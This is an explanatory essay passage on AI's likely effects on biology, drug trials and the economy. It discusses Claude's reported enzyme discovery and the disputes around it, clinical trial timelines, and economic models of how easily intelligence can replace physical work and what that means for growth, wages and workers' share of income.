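Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the virus turns the repeats into separate short pieces of RNA. In measurements other researchers had already published, these pieces made up as much as 8 percent of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these pieces, and they didn't know what the system does for the virus. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described the function as unknown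 after an update on October 28. Apparently no one has established the function since.

To find out, researchers would probably have to purify the enzyme and see what it copies, then remove the genes from a virus and watch what changes. AI can suggest these experiments and interpret the results, but each one requires growing bacteria and viruses. Scientists took 20 years to confirm what CRISPR does for bacteria, so ten weeks without an answer is not long, and even two years would be quick.

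Biologists disagree about whether finding the pattern was an important step. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026). The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and thought the finding was worth investigating further.

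There is also a dispute about who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Bot Mutiny's account includes no evidence that would settle the question.

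It is clearer how much people directed the work. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work, while Amodei said Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes an unaided search, then a second stage in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. So Claude probably noticed the repeats without help, and people played a larger part in deciding what to do about them. If Mestre's dates are right, the search took a day to find something specialists had already noticed, and neither group had published an explanation of what the system is for.

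### Clinical trials

If ART or one of Claude's protein designs led to a medicine, testing it in people would probably take longer than everything before. The trade association BIO and two data companies analysed trials in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). They give these averages:

| Stage | Time | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
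| Phase 2, first evidence on whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3, a large comparison with other treatment or a placebo | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 8% |

The regulator's review takes an eighth of this time, so instant decisions would make the whole process only 1.14 times as fast. Regulators have a larger effect through the evidence they require, which determines how many patients a trial needs and how long it follows them.

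Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statistics supports part of this. A common rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is:

patients in each group = 16 × (spread between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

Suppose patients' scores on a symptom scale typically vary by 20 points. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group to detect a 4-point improvement from a drug, but only 16 to detect a 20-point improvement. If AI designed much more effective drugs, researchers could recruit enough patients far more quickly.

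Detecting rare side effects takes a large trial, however well the drug works. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. A small trial of a very effective drug could therefore show that it helps without showing that it is safe enough for a mild illness. Regulators can accept more uncertainty about safety when the disease is deadly.

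Amodei's main example of a fast trial is the COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. In January 2020, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's sequence about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, though they relied on years of earlier research. The first volunteer received an injection on March 16, and US regulators authorised emergency use on December 18, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of 11 months.

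The nine months evidently start with that first injection. Approval after two months would have come in mid-May, when Moderna had early antibody results but no evidence that the vaccine prevented illness. To get that evidence, Moderna had to give vaccine or placebo to 30,000 people and wait for enough of them to catch the virus. Researchers could have found out sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers, but greater intelligence would not remove the ethical objections to doing so. They could have used more of the time if manufacturers and regulators had been willing to act on weaker evidence, but whether to do that is partly a judgement about risk.

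Ordinary drugs take longer to develop. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and to design a drug against it, and had a candidate by February 2021, after about 18 months. *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2 trial in June 2025. The trial's 71 patients had taken the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, so most of the four years in between was spent on other work, such as earlier safety tests, finding patients and preparing hospitals for the trial. Much of that work is paperwork and coordination, which AI could speed up. But nurses still have to examine patients and take blood, and patients have to agree to take part.

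The low success rate may give AI its greatest opportunity. If better choices of drug raised the share that pass phase 2 from 29 to 58 percent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Claude's protein designs don't yet show that AI can do this. Attaching to a target is only an early requirement, and many drugs fail because the target turns out not to matter much in people. Anthropic has announced a programme to discover drugs for neglected diseases, but R&D World notes that Anthropic hasn't said what it would do with promising candidates, which a drug company would take into clinical trials.

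Treatments for diseases that develop over decades are the hardest to test quickly. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to run until some people in the placebo group develop it. Researchers could finish sooner if they could measure a marker in the blood instead, and Amodei thinks a reliable marker of ageing may be the most important thing needed to extend life. But researchers would first have to show that changing the marker changes how long people stay healthy. AI could look for candidate markers in decades of hospital records, but at least one long trial would still have to confirm that the marker responds to treatment in the same way as the disease.

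## Growth and wages while physical work stays human

Physical work could limit the whole economy, much as slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up research. If thinking becomes almost free while people still do the building, driving and nursing, total output depends on how much more those people can produce with unlimited help from AI. Estimates of the gain range from about a fifth of today's output to more than ten times as much. Most of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

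### A model with two inputs

Suppose an economy makes everything from two inputs: physical work, P, and intelligence, I, which here means cognitive work such as planning, design and accounting. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

Y = (0.5 × P^ρ + 0.5 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, and the two 0.5s give the inputs equal weight. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity:

elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

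At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A higher elasticity means one input can more easily replace the other.

Let P and I both start at 1, so that output is also 1. Then AI raises I to 100 while P stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98

Raising I further shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so output always stays below 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of P × I, which is 10. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or 30.25.

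| Elasticity | Output when I doubles | Output when I rises 100-fold | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30.25 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work is below 1, physical work is a bottleneck that no amount of AI can remove. Körding and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation" and compare it to a baseball batter with a perfect brain, who would still miss a ball that was out of reach.

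Epoch AI illustrates the two sides with farming and cloth. Machines made farming far more productive, but people didn't want unlimited food in place of other things, so farming's share of the economy shrank. When power looms made cloth cheap in industrial Britain, textiles' share grew. If intelligence is like food, AGI would make it abundant and most spending would shift to physical goods and services. If it is like cloth, spending would shift towards whatever AI can produce. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously each group takes such bottlenecks.

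### Which elasticity to use

No one has directly measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu use a value of 0.6, taken from estimates of how easily US manufacturers can replace labour with capital. They reason that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The match is loose, because people on a production line mostly supply physical work, while the software that runs the line supplies intelligence but counts as capital.

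Epoch AI considers elasticities from 0.5 to 10. Economists use the low figure for how readily people substitute between food and other goods. The high figure is based on the pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to working from home. Output fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and Epoch AI thinks much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to these data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns readers not to rely on the exact number.

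The pandemic is weak evidence for a high elasticity. An accountant who worked from home was still doing accounts, so the pandemic changed where people worked more than what they produced. It would be stronger evidence if extra accounting had made up for missing bricklaying. Government support also propped up spending. Epoch AI acknowledges another explanation, that people could always have done much of their work remotely. That would increase the share of work open to AI without making the rest any easier to replace.

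Its other evidence comes from 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. Most are between 1 and 3, though the true value may be nearer 4 because journals seem to have favoured low estimates. But skill is a poor guide to whether someone can work remotely. Surgeons can't, while many call centre workers need no degree and could work from anywhere.

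The history of computers provides a rough test. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US income per person has nevertheless kept growing at around 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. If computing started with 2 percent of the economy, the formula gives these total gains from a 100-million-fold increase:

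- at an elasticity of 0.5, about 2 percent
- at an elasticity of 1, about 45 percent
- at an elasticity of 2, about 40,000-fold

Kording and Marinescu cite research that found computing and communications added at most one percentage point a year to growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Twenty years at that rate would add up to only 22 percent. This record makes an elasticity of 2 look very unlikely, but it is consistent with a value between 0.5 and 1. AGI might differ because it could do all cognitive work, not mainly calculation and record-keeping.

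The elasticity could also fall as AI becomes more abundant. Companies would first replace the physical activities that are easiest to do without, such as flying to meetings, and would be left with those that are harder to replace, such as growing food and repairing roofs. An elasticity measured over a small increase in AI could therefore be too high for a thousandfold increase. A value below 1 seems the better assumption for an economy that still needs people for most physical work.

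### How much output could grow

The highest possible gain depends on the elasticity and on the share of the economy that AI makes unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for it that applies at elasticities below 1:

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

Workers receive about two-thirds of US income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. That seems reasonable, since jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages. Cognitive work would then make up a third of the economy, and AI would make it unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by about 19 percent. At 0.5 it would rise by 50 percent, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

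In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". The idea comes partly from the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the whole space shuttle. Jones argues that growth will speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Epoch AI estimates a much larger gain than Jones and Tonetti's 50 percent, even at a low elasticity. It assumes that 34 percent of work is remote, that AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the people displaced move into other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles. Unlimited remote work alone would raise output by about 52 percent. The displaced workers increase the on-site workforce by 26 percent, and together the two gains multiply output by about 1.9. So the movement of workers explains much of the difference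 between the two estimates.

At an elasticity of 10, the formula gives an increase of about 30-fold if the remote workforce grows 100-fold, and 300-fold if it grows 1,000-fold, even if no one changes jobs. Epoch AI considers a tenfold increase probable. Over a decade, that would be growth of more than 25 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent a year for a doubling. Epoch AI's case for such large increases depends almost entirely on the evidence from the pandemic and from skilled workers.

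Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. AI helps researchers produce ideas, the ideas improve machines, and the better machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in US private business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

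If machines can eventually do every task, incomes in the faster version become infinite before 2060. That can't happen, but it shows that growth keeps accelerating once no task requires people. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, the two cases look the same for about 75 years.

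These results depend on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks each industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines in private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that difference could be as small as 0.1 points. The formula for the highest possible gain is a better fit if AGI arrives suddenly and takes over all cognitive work within a few years, because neither version describes that case.

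### Wages that rise and then fall

More output doesn't guarantee higher wages. In Kording and Marinescu's model, workers can do either physical or intelligence work, and each sector has its own kind of capital. AI gradually takes over intelligence tasks, which affects wages in two ways. Cheaper planning and design make physical workers more valuable, because each can produce more. But displaced office workers also move into physical jobs, so more people share the same trucks, tools and buildings.

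With the elasticities that Kording and Marinescu choose, the combined effect is approximately:

change in wages = 1.67 × (change in output − change in number of physical workers)

If automation raises output by 2 percent and the physical workforce by 1 percent, wages rise by about 1.7 percent, and they fall by the same amount if the two figures are swapped. In the paper's main simulation, wages rise while AI automates the early tasks, then fall as most people leave intelligence work.

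The fall in wages is not a firm prediction, because Kording and Marinescu had no good measurements for two important weights and picked values that would illustrate a rise and fall. One is the weight of physical work in total output, which they set at 0.20. When they raise it to 0.35, wages increase throughout.

The effect on wages also depends on the share of workers who start in physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu use 30 percent, based on a survey of which workers need to use their feet or legs. If everyone ends up in physical work, the physical workforce grows 3.3-fold, so output has to grow by more than that for wages to rise. But their definition of physical work includes surgery and classroom teaching. If 63 percent of workers start in on-site jobs, as Dingel and Neiman's figures imply, output has to grow only 1.6-fold.

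The main simulation also keeps the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. Kording and Marinescu relax this in three further simulations, in which AI takes five years to automate all intelligence work:

| AI capital doubles every | Elasticity between the sectors | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | Rise, then fall |
| 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly, then level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly, without falling |
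| 24 months | 1.33 | Fall before full automation, then rise without limit |

Doubling every six months multiplies AI capital about 1,000-fold in five years, while doubling every 24 months multiplies it less than sixfold. In both cases, the extra AI makes physical workers productive enough to outweigh the crowding. Wages level off because the simulation holds physical capital and the number of workers constant. AI capital is growing fast, so these cases seem more realistic than the one in which it never grows.

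The last row shows a conflict between output and wages. If virtual products can easily replace physical ones, AI raises output more, but customers have less need for the people who do physical work. Kording and Marinescu suggest that governments could tax virtual substitutes for in-person services during the transition, which would support wages but give up some of the benefits of AI. Their suggestion to invest more in physical capital is easier to defend. In their simulation, doubling physical capital made wages rise faster and reach a higher peak, because the new physical workers had more equipment to use.

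A single average wage can also hide large losses. An accountant who becomes a warehouse worker may earn much less even while average wages rise. The model leaves out the cost of changing jobs, including retraining and time out of work.

### How much of the income workers would keep

Wages can rise while workers' share of total income falls. The simple two-input model shows how. Suppose people do all the physical work, the owners of AI receive all the income from intelligence, and I rises to 100. Physical workers earned 0.5 in total before the change. Afterwards they would earn:

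| Elasticity | Total output | Physical workers' share | Physical workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |

Workers therefore get nearly all of a small total when the bottleneck is strong, and a small share of a much larger total when the elasticity is 2. In every row, physical workers earn more than all workers did before, when total output was 1. The table leaves out the owners of land, buildings and machines, who would take part of the physical share.

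*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, including physical work, which they do by controlling machines. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if growth can't continue without it and "supplementary" if growth can. Energy production is bottleneck work, while live entertainment might be supplementary. Computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

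A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose replacing each of a million workers would take 1,000 units of computing power, or a billion units in total. Workers receive half of all income if computers supply another billion units, and 1 percent if computers supply 99 billion, although each worker earns the same in both cases. As computing power keeps growing, workers' share of income approaches zero.

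Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By these estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as today's computers. The world's computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them, or fewer times if AI can do the same work with less computation than a brain.

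Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and work as they do now. The argument fails if land or minerals are scarce, because people in that zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Individual workers could still earn less. Once computers can do the last task that only electricians could do, electricians' pay falls to the cost of replacing them.

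How suddenly pay falls depends on what had been holding automation back. Restrepo expects sudden falls if automation lacked an algorithm, and gradual ones if it lacked computing power. A shortage of robots should work like a shortage of computing power, because factories would need years to build enough robots even if good control software appeared overnight. Electricians' pay would therefore probably fall gradually. Before that, they could earn more because their skills would be scarce.

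Other models share Restrepo's result about workers' share. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) observes that in every standard model of automation, workers' share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. An essential task that machines can never do would prevent this.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds such a task, assuming that computers can do all cognitive work at a modest cost but that at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. With an elasticity of 1, workers' share settles at the physical share of the economy, such as 50 percent, however much computing grows. This result holds only at an elasticity of exactly 1. Below 1, workers' share keeps rising, as in the first row of the table above. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, too, permanent human tasks eventually push capital's share down to zero.

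### Bara's 80-year gap

Bara also works through an example in which machines can eventually do physical work but need ten million times as much computing power for it. Cognitive work becomes fully automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.1 years, a gap of about 80 years. The gap depends on only two numbers:

gap = ln(physical cost ÷ cognitive cost) ÷ growth rate of computing

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a cost ratio of ten million and Bara's growth rate of 0.2 (about 22 percent a year), the gap is 16.1 ÷ 0.2, or 81 years. If computing doubles every year, the growth rate is 0.69 and the gap shrinks to 23 years. Changing the cost ratio matters as well:

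| Growth of computing | Gap if physical work costs 10 million times as much | Gap if it costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 22 percent a year | 81 years | 35 years |
| Doubles every year | 23 years | 10 years |
| Doubles every six months | 12 years | 5 years |

The example economy has only about half a million full-time workers. A larger workforce would delay both dates equally without changing the gap.

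Bara's example assumes that physical skills cost ten million times as much to compute as reasoning, which looks too high. Bara estimates that a language model uses 10^11 to 10^13 operations to answer a reasoning question, while physical skills need 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. These units aren't comparable, but even if they were, the ratio could be anywhere from 100 to ten million. Specialised robot models can also run on small onboard computers. Robots still perform many tasks badly, but controlling them doesn't seem to require vastly more computation than answering difficult questions.

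The formula also covers only the cost of computing, so it can't predict how long it will take to build good robot hands or a large fleet, which now seem likely to cause much of the delay. A gap of 20 years is still possible, but Bara's calculation gives little support for a gap of 80.

### Ways to raise the limit

Better designs could make physical work more productive. One reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that AI could design robots and the factories to make them. Their model leaves this out, and all their simulations hold the productivity of physical workers and machines fixed. If better tools and methods doubled physical workers' output, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. A tenfold gain, as estimated for AI-directed labour, would raise it to 20, although part of that gain comes from better management, which the model already counts as intelligence.

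So a ceiling on the benefits of AI isn't permanent. It describes how far output can rise with today's physical methods, which AI would help to change. The ceiling is most useful for the first few years, before companies have had time to test new designs and replace their equipment.

Customers can also replace some physical goods and services with virtual ones. A video call can replace a business trip, and a doctor can treat some patients without a physical examination. But people still need food and housing, and this substitution helps less when they spend more of their income on things that AI can't deliver through a screen.

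Displaced office workers could make a larger difference. To see how much, divide the economy into three equal parts: cognitive labour, physical labour, and machines and buildings. Then let AI make cognitive labour unlimited. The same kind of formula gives these increases in output:

| What else changes | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% |
| Half of the displaced workers take physical jobs | 39% | 80% |
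| All of them do | 48% | 100% |
| All of them do, and machines and buildings double too | 138% | 200% |

Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent is therefore pessimistic, because it leaves everyone displaced by AI without work. If those workers move into physical work, the first half add more to output than the second half, because each additional worker has less equipment to use. Doubling the equipment as well adds more than moving the workers does.

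Equipment takes time to build, though. Capital used by US businesses grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, according to data cited by Kording and Marinescu, and at that rate it would double in about 21 years. Higher profits from AI would encourage companies to invest more, and people who had lost office jobs could help build the equipment. Growth would be much faster once robots could build robots, but by then human labour would no longer be the bottleneck.

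### What the evidence shows so far

By 2025, AI had raised productivity a lot in some jobs but only slightly across the economy. Studies that Kording and Marinescu review found gains of 15 to 56 percent on particular tasks. But when Bick and colleagues surveyed US workers in late 2024, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their work time, or 1.4 percent averaged across all workers. Even if people turned all that time into extra output, the gain would be smaller than a normal year of economic growth.

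Employment had changed little as well. Humlum and Vestergaard found in Danish government records that firms' adoption of chatbots had no effect on employment, while the workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time. Adoption was incomplete. Challapally and colleagues found that only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced AI tools built for their own business, compared with 40 percent for general language models.

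Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that demand fell for the work AI could do, but a rise in overall demand for labour offset much of the loss. Less exposed occupations, such as preparing and serving food, lost some of their share of employment because firms that didn't use AI grew more slowly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if office workers were crowding into manual jobs.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in intelligence jobs falls. (They accidentally wrote "rises" in their article for a general audience.) Hampole and colleagues' results therefore suggest that AI was still raising average wages in 2025. They don't show that it will keep doing so, because in the model, wages rise at first even in the cases where they later fall.

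Workers' share of income is harder to interpret. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for US private business, it was 67 percent in both 1975 and 2000, then fell to 58 percent by 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so language models can't explain most of that decline. Any further fall by 2026 may be due to AI, or to whatever was already reducing the share.

Hiring and pay figures are similarly hard to interpret. Fewer vacancies for junior programmers could mean that AI is replacing them, or that technology companies hired too many people a few years earlier. Higher pay for electricians could mean that physical work has become a bottleneck, but it could also come from retirements or data centre construction. If data centres are the cause, AI would be creating the shortage, but through a building boom that may end.

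EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can fare differently, depending on how the exposed tasks fit with the rest of the job. When AI takes over the supporting tasks, the tasks left to people can become more valuable. Lower prices can also bring in more customers, as happened at bank branches after cash machines became common.

A more basic difficulty is that AI's effect is still too small to reveal the elasticity. In the two-input model, a 10 percent increase in intelligence raises output by 4.8 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 4.9 percent at an elasticity of 1 or 2. Output statistics couldn't detect differences that small, even though a hundredfold increase in intelligence would multiply output by 1.98, 10 and 30.25 at those three elasticities.

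The share of income that goes to physical work would be more informative, because the direction it moves depends on the elasticity. After the same 10 percent increase, it rises from 50 to 52.4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 50 at an elasticity of 1, and falls to 48.8 at an elasticity of 2. Manual occupations had 44 percent of US jobs and 30 percent of earnings in 2023. If their share of earnings rises for several years while AI spreads, and the rise isn't limited to trades that build data centres, that would be good evidence for an elasticity below 1.
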